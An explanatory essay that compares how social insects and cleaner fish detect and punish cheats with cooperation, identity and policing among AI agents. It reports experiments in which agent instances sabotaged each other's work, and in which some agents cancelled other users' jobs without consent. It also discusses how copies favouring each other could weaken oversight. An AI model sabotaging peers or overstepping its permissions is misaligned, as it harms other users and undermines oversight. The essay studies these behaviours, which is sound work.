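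The four-player public goods game shows how much overlap is enough. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, including the giver. Suppose an agent values every other player's payoff at a weight *w*, where 0 means that it ignores the others and 1 means that it values their payoffs as much as its own. A contributed token is then worth

0.4 + 3 × 0.4*w* = 0.4 + 1.2*w*

to the agent, and a token it keeps is worth 1, so it contributes when *w* exceeds 0.5. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule. The giver loses 0.6, the others gain 1.2 between them, and *w* takes the place of *r*.

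With *n* players and a multiplier *m*, the threshold is (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)). At a multiplier of 1.6, that is 0.25 for two players, 0.5 for four and 0.6 for sixteen, so larger groups need more shared interest to cooperate without enforcement. Below the threshold, shared interest still reduces the fine needed to make an agent give. In a group of four, an agent with *w* = 0.3 keeps all its tokens, but it would lose only 0.24 for each one it gave. A fine of just over 2.4 tokens would make it give all ten, compared with just over 6 for a wholly selfish agent.

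An operator can change an agent's goal with one line of text, whereas an insect's parentage fixes its relatedness to others for life. Long and Teplica told some agents to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff. Two operators who want their agents to cooperate could agree to use the collective-welfare instruction, but each would have to trust the other to do so.

Shared weights could also support cooperation without a shared goal. If a player is certain that the other three will choose as it does, it is choosing between everyone giving (16 tokens each) and everyone keeping (10 each), and it should give even if *w* is zero. This only works if the agents reason that way and their prompts do not lead them to different choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which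 each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to defect at the same time and lowered their total reward.

### Shared weights with separate goals

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of one model incompatible goals by telling each to translate the same software into a different programming language. They worked for four hours, at first without knowing about each other. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

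The outcome of the conflict depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losing agents gave up their assignments. Instances of each older model also had identical weights, so identical weights cannot explain the truces.

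Users' goals more often compete only in part. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied 77 scenarios in which several users draw on one resource: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's full calendar, or a group order or booking. In one arrangement, a single agent (the coordinator) served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The results for two Claude models were as follows:

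| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

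In the computing-budget setting, 4 to 16 researchers wanted more computing than the budget allowed. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher in total. The interference still counts as cheating when it frees budget for the agent's own user, because another user bears the loss.

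These gaps reflect more than the effect of separate goals. A coordinator also has every user's request in a single context, and Paliskara and colleagues found that poor communication and follow-through caused much of the teams' trouble. In the clinic, they told every agent to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Each agent still served one patient, but success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators. In the group orders and bookings, the request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of episodes, but it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67%.

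Separate goals probably matter most in the computing-budget setting, the one closest to a public goods game. There the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and tried to maximize total value, which in effect gave all users equal weight. It improved the results of Claude teams of every size.

### Whether agents favour their own kind

Even without a common goal, agents might treat copies of themselves, or AI models in general, better than others. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between items using two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and each pair appeared in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the language models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. Human judges chose it for 36%, 61%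 and 58%, but these figures are rough because there were only 13 judges, all research assistants. When the older GPT-3.5 had written the descriptions, models and people chose its version for similar shares of films (56% and 57%).

Models may like a style that all of them share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model prefers its *own* text. The analysis controlled for how attractive each model's text was to all the models and how strongly each model favoured model-written text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, and randomly reassigning the models produced a difference at least that large 14% of the time. The data could reliably reveal only a preference of 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one is possible. The five models are from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that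 measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

A preference that all models share is a poor substitute for relatedness, because it extends to models working for a rival. Games are a better test than choosing a description, because an agent gives up nothing by choosing a description but has to give something up in a game.

Long and Teplica first paired different models in a two-player public goods game. They told some that the opponent was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was a copy of themselves. This changed contributions by up to 4 points out of 10. Models given the collective instruction generally contributed less when told they were playing a copy, and models given the selfish instruction contributed more, though Llama 4 followed neither pattern. In a second version, with reworded prompts and no reminders of the opponent's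 identity, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less with supposed copies, whatever their instructions.

The results were mixed again with four real copies. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies, whereas Llama 4 with the selfish instruction gave less. If these models placed extra weight on a copy's payoff, this information should never have lowered their contributions.

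Group labels have a similarly weak effect when agents must give something up to favour their group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out that earlier studies found strong favouritism towards arbitrarily labelled groups only when agents lost nothing by giving points. When agents could keep the points themselves, the effect collapsed in every model that had shown it. The agents were influenced more by what they had seen other members do. In all fifteen models, favouritism fell to near zero after a history of equal treatment, and it reversed after agents saw their own group favour the other side.

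Labels can also do harm. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) varied the model-family label that agents in mixed groups saw for each other, to test whether labels would create factions. Cooperation got worse, as the title indicates.

An agent can favour its copies only if it treats them as connected to itself, and models do not do this by default. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context and goal. Fewer than 1% of responses called it "me". They then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, which did not mention preferences or intentions. After training, the share was 70% in versions that identified with their weights, 80% in versions that identified with their goal, and zero in versions that identified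 with the single running process.

The first two kinds also became more willing to let an identical copy replace them, approving this in 74% and 95% of responses, compared with 47% before training. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would act on them. But the answers suggest that developers could accidentally create something like kinship between copies through the way they describe a model to itself. If copies favoured each other, one copy would be a less reliable overseer of another.

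### Why near-identical agents still need enforcement

If every agent in a group valued the others' payoffs as much as its own, no agent in the public goods game would gain by keeping tokens, and enforcement might seem unnecessary.

The cells of an animal's body are close to this situation. They descend from one fertilised egg and are almost genetically identical, so natural selection gives them nearly the same interest. But cells can mutate as they divide, and some mutant cells multiply and form cancers that harm the body. Ågren and colleagues describe several forms of enforcement against them. DNA damage can trigger a cell to kill itself. Some mutant blood stem cells turn into a type that no longer divides. Tissues can physically push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system destroys others.

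Elephants have far more cells than humans, but a smaller share of elephants die of cancer. This may be because elephants have multiple copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one. Elephant cells self-destruct much more readily than human cells after DNA damage.

An AI agent's weights do not change while it works, but its context changes with every message. A copy that reads a malicious instruction or stores a false entry in its memory may start to pursue a different goal, even though its weights are still identical to those of the other copies. The other copies would then serve their original goal by stopping it. This meets the first condition for policing in insects, which is that the police gain when the cheat fails.

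Agents may not intervene even when they have a reason to. After one recent incident involving a swarm of AI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm.

The comparison with cells also fails when the fault is in the weights. A new mutation starts in one cell and leaves the defences of the surrounding cells intact, but a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy, including any copy that checks the others. Restarting a copy can clear a corrupted context, but it does not remove a flaw in the weights.

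A closer biological parallel is the facial cancer that spreads between Tasmanian devils. According to Ågren and colleagues, it appears to spread because the devils vary too little in the genes that help the immune system reject foreign tissue, so a tumour that escapes one animal's defences can escape many others'. Similarly, a message that deceives one copy of a model is likely to deceive the rest.

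Experiments confirm that copies tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Anagnou and Salge would not call this a norm, because no agent was responding to whether the others conformed. In another trial, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all sent requests rapidly to try to get through, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

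Agents can coordinate badly even when none of them is selfish, and small differences between them can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents had no number in their prompts, 5.12 when all nine had the same number and 7.25 when each had a different one. Google's Gemini also reached 7.25 with different numbers, up from 5.04 with none. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition, so the numbers did not help it.

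Giving copies different numbers can help them divide up work, but it does not remove a flaw they share. A checker built on a different model is more promising, if it makes different mistakes. The shared preference that Laurito and colleagues found suggests that models from different developers may share some blind spots, at least when they judge text.

Common interest within a group also does not protect people outside it. In a separate study of simulated consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that agents working towards a common goal reached solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. Policing by agents that share the team's goal would not necessarily correct this, because the less ethical solutions served that goal.

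## How cheats are recognised in insect colonies and among AI agents

Sanctioning a cheat requires knowing both that a breach occurred and who committed it. In Long and Teplica's games, contributors who saw only the group's total knew that a breach had occurred but not who was responsible. Similarly, a honeybee that finds a worker's egg can tell only that some worker laid it. She can eat the egg without identifying the layer, but a cheat has to be identified before it can be attacked, fined or excluded.

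### Fertility signals on eggs and bodies

An insect's outer layer, the cuticle, is coated with hydrocarbons, waxy compounds that stop the insect from drying out. The blood carries them to the cuticle and the ovaries, so similar compounds end up on the eggs. Ants recognise nestmates by the blend of hydrocarbons, which also differs between breeding and non-breeding ants. *The Regulation of Worker Reproduction in the Ant Aphaenogaster cockerelli* (Smith, 2011) reports that researchers had by then described this difference in 21 species.

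In the Florida carpenter ant, compounds associated with fertility make up about half of the hydrocarbons on an established queen, and her eggs have a similar coating. Workers' eggs lack some of these compounds. According to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, workers destroy fewer worker-laid eggs if experimenters coat the eggs in queen hydrocarbons. Results like this may be clearer in the laboratory than in nature. Van Zweden, Heinze and colleagues (2009) compared the two settings for another queen signal in *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals*, whose subtitle refers to "deceptive laboratory simplicity".

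In 2009, Adrian Smith, Bert Hölldobler and Jürgen Liebig tested whether ants also use the signal on the body to find cheats. They studied the desert ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli*, whose fertile females carry a lot of one hydrocarbon, pentacosane. As Arizona State University's *Hydrocarbon afterglow reveals reproductive cheaters* describes, Smith painted pentacosane onto an infertile worker and put her back in her colony, where nestmates bit and attacked her. In a colony with no queen, where some workers were already laying, the ants ignored painted workers. The ants therefore treat the compound as evidence of cheating only when the colony has a queen.

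A commentary, *Social evolution* (2009), called this the first direct proof that a single hydrocarbon on the body triggers policing. *Honest and dishonest communication in social insects*, a review from the same year, found that the few tests of synthetic "queen substances" had failed, except those of pentacosane and a honeybee queen's compound that suppresses workers' ovaries. For every other species, the evidence linking a particular compound to the colony's response was mostly correlational.

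To cheat undetected, a worker needs eggs that smell like the queen's and a body that does not. Liebig argues that she cannot have both, because the hydrocarbons on her eggs and body are physiologically linked, so changing one changes the other. In *A. cockerelli* ants, for example, workers' eggs carry the queen's signal and nestmates leave them alone, but they attack the layer because her own body gives her away. Florida carpenter ant workers that lay at a very low rate smell much like sterile ones, and nestmates do not attack them but do eat their eggs.

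Smith's genetic data suggest that recognising egg-laying workers is enough to keep workers' sons rare. *A. cockerelli* queens mate with about one male each, so relatedness alone would favour workers' sons. A colony of 5,000 to 8,000 workers occupies up to five nests, only one of which houses the queen. Workers kept away from her start laying viable eggs within two weeks. Yet none of the 297 males Smith tested from seven colonies was a worker's son. If workers had produced more than 1.5% of males, the sample would probably have revealed it.

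### Marking an offender for others to punish

In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, one ant detects a breach and others punish it. Colonies have about 80 workers, and only the top-ranked female breeds. Below her are three to five high-ranking workers that do little work and are in line to replace her. When one of them challenges her, she may rub her sting against the challenger and run away. One to six low-ranking workers then bite the challenger's legs and antennae and hold her still, taking turns for up to three or four days. The challenger typically loses her rank and any chance of breeding, and occasionally the workers kill her.

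The mark comes from the Dufour's gland, which empties through the sting. In *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant*, Monnin, Ratnieks and Jones (2002) dissected this gland from nine top females, 11 second-ranked workers and 16 low-ranking ones. They chilled second-ranked workers from other colonies to keep them from struggling, smeared half a gland on each, returned her to her own nest and filmed her for 30 minutes. Nestmates immobilised the smeared worker more often, and for longer, when the gland came from a top female. She lost her rank in 4 of 9 trials with a top female's gland and in 2 of 27 with any other. The numbers are small, and the trials were not fully independent because some ants went through as many as eight.

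The low-ranking ants punished the smeared workers because of the mark alone, although those workers had not just challenged anyone. The glands came from strangers, so it did not matter whose mark it was. This system spares the top female a fight, but it makes punishment depend heavily on her accusation.

Monnin and colleagues offer two possible reasons why other workers do not mark their rivals or the top female herself. One is that only a fully fertile ant can make the substance; second-ranked workers had a chemical blend intermediate between those of top females and low-ranking workers. The other is that if forged marks kept bringing down breeders, low-ranking workers would do better to ignore the mark, and it would stop working for everyone. Low-ranking workers are usually the top female's daughters, so they are more closely related to her offspring (0.5) than to a sister's (0.375). A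 new breeder also needs about six weeks to mate and become fully fertile, which delays the rearing of young.

Smith found that *A. cockerelli* queens use a similar mark, which can endanger the queen herself. He took groups of 50 workers away from their queen until they laid eggs, then put her back and filmed for 20 hours. In all five trials the queen attacked a laying worker, bending the tip of her abdomen towards it, and other workers seized her victim. In four trials they also seized the queen. Two workers and one queen died. Smith's explanation is that a queen sometimes gets the marking substance on herself. In a second experiment he coated infertile workers with gland extracts, and only the queen's extract made nestmates hold and pull the coated ant.

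### Wasps with painted faces

The signals so far depend on chemistry that an ant cannot easily change. A paper wasp's facial markings look much easier to fake, since there is no obvious physical reason why a weak wasp could not grow a strong wasp's pattern. In *Polistes dominulus*, females with more broken-up black facial markings tend to win more fights, and strangers assess each other by the pattern. In 2004, as Milius reported in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Tibbetts and Dale altered wasps' markings with model-aeroplane paint. Ordinary wasps fought the altered wasps for an unusually long time, but paint that preserved the natural pattern had no such effect.

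That result left open how a wasp knows that a rival's face is false. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested the effects of face and behaviour separately. They painted some queens' faces to look like those of the strongest quarter of the population, gave others six doses of a hormone substitute that makes wasps more dominant, gave some both treatments, and gave some neither. Each queen then spent two hours with an untreated rival of nearly the same weight, collected at least 5 km away. There were 81 trials, about 20 for each of the four groups, and the person scoring the videos did not know which treatment a wasp had received.

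| Treatment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neither | Little aggression, stable ranks |
| Strong face only | More aggression from the rival, more reversals of rank |
| Dominant behaviour only | Rank more often left unsettled |
| Both | Little aggression, stable ranks |

A strong-looking face therefore drew no extra aggression when a wasp's behaviour matched it. Tibbetts and Izzo call the extra aggression punishment, but they explain it by the rival's immediate interest: a wasp that meets a strong face and weak behaviour can win a higher rank by continuing to fight. She gains even if the bluffer doesn't behave better later, so this is not punishment under Clutton-Brock and Parker's stricter definition. It still deters bluffing, and it avoids the problem of who will take on the burden of punishing. In brief contests over something of little value, however, wasps accept the face without testing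 it.

Some other populations have not given the same result. Tibbetts and Izzo caught their wasps in Michigan, where the species is a newcomer. Cervo, Dapporto and colleagues (2008) found no link between facial markings and size or rank among wasps in Italy, where the species is native, and Green and Field (2011) found no evidence of a status signal in a Spanish population. However, *Facial Patterns are a Conventional Signal of Agonistic Ability in Polistes exclamans* (Tibbetts and Sheehan, 2011) reports that a second American species also judges rivals by their faces. The experiment with paint and hormones is good evidence that wasps can check a signal against behaviour, but it doesn't show that they do so everywhere.

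### What keeps the signals honest, and how insects get round them

A signal can be honest because it shares a cause with the condition it reveals. Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* that, in the common wasp, juvenile hormone controls both fertility and the production of the chemicals that reveal it. A worker could therefore hardly activate her ovaries without also producing those chemicals.

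The link is not perfect. *Honest and dishonest communication in social insects* cites species in which the fertility blend appears before any eggs do. It also describes workers that do not lay beside a queen who has stopped laying for the winter, but start when experimenters remove her. The signal seems to track whether a female will soon be able to lay more than whether she has already laid.

The same review puts more weight on the danger to a cheat of being caught while she is still becoming fertile. In the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, experimenters separated workers from the established breeder and later returned them. Nestmates violently attacked those that had only just begun to lay. Only the old breeder attacked workers that had been away long enough to become fully fertile. By then, their scent matched that of a legitimate breeder.

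Insects have other ways round recognition:

- *Borrowing an identity.* Some winged males of the ant *Cardiocondyla obscurior* smell like females, which protects them from wingless males that would kill them. Parasitic ants copy their hosts' scent or carry almost none. The anarchistic and Cape honeybees described earlier apparently do the same with eggs.
- *Choosing whom to fool.* Workers of *Formica fusca* got into unrelated colonies at a rate of 2.4%, mostly colonies whose scent resembled their own, according to *Similarities in recognition cues lead to the infiltration of non-nestmates*. The environment explained about half of the variation in scent and genes about a quarter, so a similar smell is weak evidence of kinship.
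- *False accusation.* The parasitic ant *Harpagoxenus sublaevis* smears host workers with the contents of its Dufour's gland, and their own nestmates then fight them, sometimes to the death.

The review attributes the parasites' success partly to their rarity. A host colony encounters few of them, so selection for hosts that can detect the deception is weak.

### Why an AI agent's identity is cheap

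An ant has one body, and her history stays linked to it. An AI agent's name is a database entry, and the operator can change either the name or the agent without changing the other.

If an agent takes payment for a job and does not deliver, its operator can register it again under a new name, and the complaint stays with the old one. The operator can also keep a name with a good record and put a different model behind it, so that the record no longer describes the system using the name. If several copies share a name, a victim may not know which copy acted or whether the others would have done the same. An operator with many accounts can have them praise one another or all accuse the same competitor. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a *Sybil attack*.

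In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined how a community is harmed when people online can change their names freely. In their model, players meet at random in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and can return under a new name at any time. Players can sustain cooperation only by treating newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues", because otherwise a cheat could escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer. No other arrangement does substantially better.

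In the public goods game, a free-rider among three contributors ends the round with 22 tokens instead of the 16 it would get by contributing. Suppose that groups form afresh each round from a large pool, and that players refuse to play with a known cheat, who then ends the round with 10. If players can change names at will and newcomers can join immediately, a cheat can take a new name after every round and get 22 each time. If newcomers must sit out one round first, the cheat alternates between 22 and 10 and averages 16, the same as an honest player. If they must sit out two rounds, the cheat's average falls to 14, less than an honest player gets. But honest newcomers must also wait, and each loses 12 tokens because other players cheat.

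This assumes one name at a time, which is reasonable for a wasp but not for an operator. If the 10 tokens belong to the operator and not to the name, an operator with three names can play one while the other two wait, and take 22 every round, so waiting no longer deters cheating. A fee of more than 6 tokens per name still would, because each name can be used to cheat only once. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, along with a less wasteful remedy in which a trusted body issues each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for a given community, so that the person stays anonymous but cannot start again. For AI agents, the equivalent would have to be one identifier per operator, since limiting an agent to one name achieves little if its operator can make another agent.

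### Registration on Moltbook

Joining Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, takes little effort. An agent sends the site a single request, with no credentials, and a human then verifies the agent through an email and a post on the social network X. Most of what is known about this procedure comes from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which uses 40 days of activity by some 120,000 agents.

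The second step ties the agent only to an email address and an X account, both of which are free. It does not establish which model is running, or that a model rather than a person is writing the posts. It also did not limit operators to one agent each. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, who found the site's database exposed in early 2026, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents.

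Moltbook later added a file of rules that limited how often agents could act and restricted what new agents could do in its communities. The restrictions on new agents are a mild form of Friedman and Resnick's dues, and an operator can wait them out by registering agents early.

The agents' self-descriptions were no better as evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Other wasps are likely to fight a paper wasp whose face doesn't match its behaviour, but agents on Moltbook hardly ever downvoted each other for anything. They also published API keys and login tokens, the strings of characters that software uses to prove its identity. Anyone who copies one can act as its owner until somebody cancels it, whereas an ant can't pass on the Dufour's gland that produces her chemical signals.

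### Identifiers for agents and their operators

Most proposals for fixing this treat which agent is acting and who answers for it as separate questions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system. Anyone dealing with the instance could use it to look up information about the underlying system, including past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on the person behind the agent. In its design, an agent carries a signed token showing who delegated a task to it and what it may do. The design extends the existing protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

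Some schemes are already in use. With Web Bot Auth, an agent's software signs its requests to websites with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key published by the company behind the agent. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. Visa built its scheme for shopping agents on the same method. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists a company's agents in the directory that holds its employees' accounts, so that an administrator can see and disable the agents.

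Like the top female's mark in *Dinoponera*, a signature of this kind is something outsiders can recognise but cannot easily produce. It shows which company's key signed a request, but not whether the agent behaves well. It also does not show which of the company's millions of users gave the order, unless the company keeps that record and will disclose it.

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, instead has no company in the middle. Anyone can register an agent in one public list and leave feedback about it in another. The history is hard to erase, but it is of limited use against a cheat who can abandon a bad record and register again for little more than a transaction fee. ERC-8004 also acknowledges that Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake identities, can inflate an agent's reputation.

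All of these schemes are voluntary. An operator who intends to cheat has no reason to sign anything as long as websites and other agents deal with unsigned agents on the same terms. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, distrust of strangers gives an identifier its value, so the schemes will probably be most effective where a counterparty can refuse to deal with strangers, as a bank can. They also work better on an operator that would lose a lot if its name were discredited, such as a company with customers and a bank account, than on someone with a spare email address.

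### Logs, and who can read them

Cheating is easier to investigate among AI agents than among insects because agents' actions leave a written record. Honeybees lose the evidence once a worker's egg hatches, but agents act by sending text and calling software, all of which a computer can store indefinitely. A reader can check what an agent had in its context when it acted, including whether it had received the request it ignored or whether somebody else's message had misled it. Some experimental systems pass these records to a second language model, which judges whether a reported breach took place.

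Moltbook's public record shows how agents' instructions can help identify who is responsible for a breach. Zerhoudi and colleagues downloaded 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. On 11 and 12 February, new posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. Every 30 minutes, the agents were fetching a file of instructions from Moltbook and carrying it out, and the researchers used 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files to trace the surge to a change in those instructions. From inside the network, it looked as if thousands of agents had started flooding it at the same moment. A system that penalised each account for flooding would have identified the breach correctly but punished the wrong party. Insect policing rarely faces this problem, because no third party can change every worker's behaviour overnight.

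The public record is also incomplete, because it contains what agents posted under pseudonyms but not the private instructions their operators gave them. Other agents on a platform usually see only this record. The platform also holds account details, and the company that hosts a model can store requests and replies, subject to its privacy terms. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machine, no hosting company sees the requests or replies.

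Normally, only the operator can assemble the whole transcript, including the goal the operator set, the contents of the agent's memory, every action and any reasoning the model wrote down. That reasoning does not always reliably explain why the model acted. When an agent cheats on its operator's behalf, the operator has the most to lose from showing anyone the transcript, and can delete or edit it unless a host or platform has kept its own copy.

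## When animals punish cheats and whether it works

An animal that has identified a cheat may do best to leave it alone, because an attack takes time and energy, risks injury, and may not stop the cheating. Punishment can sustain cooperation only if the cheat loses more than it gains by cheating and the punisher gains back at least as much as it loses by attacking.

Suppose that cheating brings an animal *G* more than cooperating would, that punishment follows with probability *p*, and that each punishment costs the cheat *L*. On average the animal gains *G* − *pL* by cheating, so punishment deters it if

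*pL* > *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a one-in-five chance of punishment, the loss must exceed 10/0.2 = 50 to deter cheating. If punishment were certain, any loss above 10 would be enough. When punishment is unlikely, deterrence may be impossible because the required loss can be more than the cheat has. In the public goods game, a lone free-rider gains 6 tokens by cheating and ends with 22. If the others fine it one time in five, the fine has to exceed 30 tokens to deter it. Even a fine of all 22 would work only if the others imposed it more than 27% of the time.

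For the punisher, let *k* be the cost of the attack and *b* the benefit of each later encounter in which the target cooperates instead of cheating. If the attack brings about *n* such encounters, punishing pays when

*nb* > *k*.

If a punisher loses 3 units by attacking and gains 1 each time the cheat behaves better afterwards, it needs at least four such encounters to make a net gain. It gains nothing if it never meets the cheat again or if the cheat immediately forgets the attack. If the cheat fights back, the punisher's loss, *k*, is larger.

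### Punishment between cleaner wrasse

Male and female cleaner wrasse often inspect a client together. A cleaner that bites gets a mouthful of mucus, but the client usually leaves, and both cleaners lose the rest of the meal. Each cleaner should therefore try to bite first, as the biologist Redouan Bshary explains in CORDIS's *Cleaner fish dish out punishment*. Yet pairs usually give clients better service than single cleaners do. According to *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior*, this is mainly because females cooperate more when they work beside a male.

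*Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2010) tested whether the male's chasing explains this, using eight pairs in captivity. A Plexiglas plate replaced the client. It held fish flakes to represent parasites, and prawn, which cleaners prefer, to represent mucus. The experimenters removed the plate as soon as either fish ate prawn, then presented a plate again 60 seconds later and recorded what each fish ate.

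Males chased females more often when the female had caused the plate's removal. After a chase, females were less likely to eat prawn from the second plate, and all eight ate more flake relative to prawn than before. The males got more food as a result. In other trials, a temporary partition kept the male from chasing. Females that had cheated were then just as likely to cheat again, and the males ate no more than before. Losing the plate was therefore not enough to change the females' behaviour. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the three differences after chasing had *p*-values between 0.008 and 0.03, and the same three comparisons with the partition had values between 0.35 and 1.0. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if chance alone were at work.)

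The effect of a chase wears off quickly. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, analysed 269 occasions on which a female ate prawn. The harder the male chased her, the less likely she was to eat prawn again one minute later, although the result was only just significant. In a larger set of 509 occasions, harder chasing had no detectable effect on her behaviour in the next trial, 30 to 60 minutes later. But a cleaner has about 2,300 interactions with clients a day, or roughly three a minute if it works for twelve hours. Even if a chase improves the female's behaviour for only a few minutes, the male can benefit during visits from several clients.

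The same experiment paired each female with her usual partner and with a male she did not know. Males were harsher to the unfamiliar females, who cooperated more in response. If males punished for long-term benefit, they should have been harsher to their usual partners, whom they would meet again. Raihani and colleagues suggest that a male loses less when his own partner cheats, because she may turn the extra food into eggs that he will fertilise. They could not rule out that males were simply establishing dominance over a newcomer.

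Females also seem to cheat less when the male can see them. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) gave females from 12 pairs a plate with 12 flake items and two prawn items while the male waited behind a partition. The females ate an average of 4.5 flake items before taking prawn when the partition was transparent, and 3.6 when it was opaque. This difference was larger among females whose partners punished more. However, an opaque partition also hides the male from the female, so she may have been reacting to his apparent absence rather than to what he could see.

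Cheating out of sight did not protect the females. Once released, males were more likely to punish a female that had eaten few flakes, whether or not they had been able to watch her. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that something in a female's behaviour afterwards reveals that she cheated. In a second experiment, females could choose between feeding behind a transparent barrier and an opaque one. At first they favoured the opaque barrier when the male would otherwise have seen them. Males punished that choice more often, and in later trials the females preferred the transparent barrier.

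### Higher stakes and potential rivals

In a study published in 2011, Raihani and another team varied how much food the male stood to lose. Practical Fishkeeping's *Male Cleaners punish cheating females according to size* reports that twelve pairs received plates with two prawn items and either four or eight flakes. The researchers counted how often the male chased the female in the 30 seconds after she cheated and so ended the meal. Males punished most severely when the plate had held eight flakes and the female was close to their own size. When the female was relatively small, the number of flakes made no significant difference.

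In a second experiment, the team formed similar-sized and dissimilar-sized pairs from 11 females and 15 males. Males punished cheating females more harshly when the two were similar in size. The more severely a male punished, the less likely the female was to take prawn again from a second plate a minute later.

All cleaner wrasse start life as females, and the largest fish in a group becomes male. One male controls a harem of up to 16 females and usually cleans with the biggest, who is also his most likely rival. In *Fish weight-watchers* (2011), Raihani suggests that a male may punish a cheating partner partly to stop her eating enough to grow and challenge him.

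This second motive makes the chases harder to classify. If a male gained only by keeping a rival small, chasing would benefit him even if the female never served clients better, and it would not be punishment in Clutton-Brock and Parker's sense. Raihani and Bshary discuss such a case in the coral goby, a fish whose dominant females may evict any subordinate that grows too close to them in size. Eviction removes a competitor at once, whatever the subordinate does next. Male wrasse probably have both motives, because rivalry does not explain why a male chases a large female more after losing eight flakes than after losing four, and lost food does not explain why he treats a large female more harshly than a small one.

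### Client fish that chase cleaners

Client fish also punish cleaners that bite them. Clients with only one cleaning station in their home range chase the cleaner, whereas those that can reach several tend to leave for another station. Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, imitated both responses with a plate on a lever.

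The researchers first offered 24 cleaners a plate with seven prawn items and seven flake items. On average, 91% of the first seven items a cleaner ate were prawn. The cleaners then had six learning trials over two days. For eight cleaners, eating prawn made the plate chase them around the aquarium for a second or two. For another eight, the plate withdrew for a minute. For the last eight, nothing happened.

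In the final test, the plate no longer responded to anything the cleaners did. The first seven items eaten by the control group were all prawn. The other two groups ate significantly less prawn than at the start, and all eight fish in the group that the plate had chased ate less. The test does not completely isolate the effect of chasing, because the chasing plate had also disappeared after a cleaner's second prawn.

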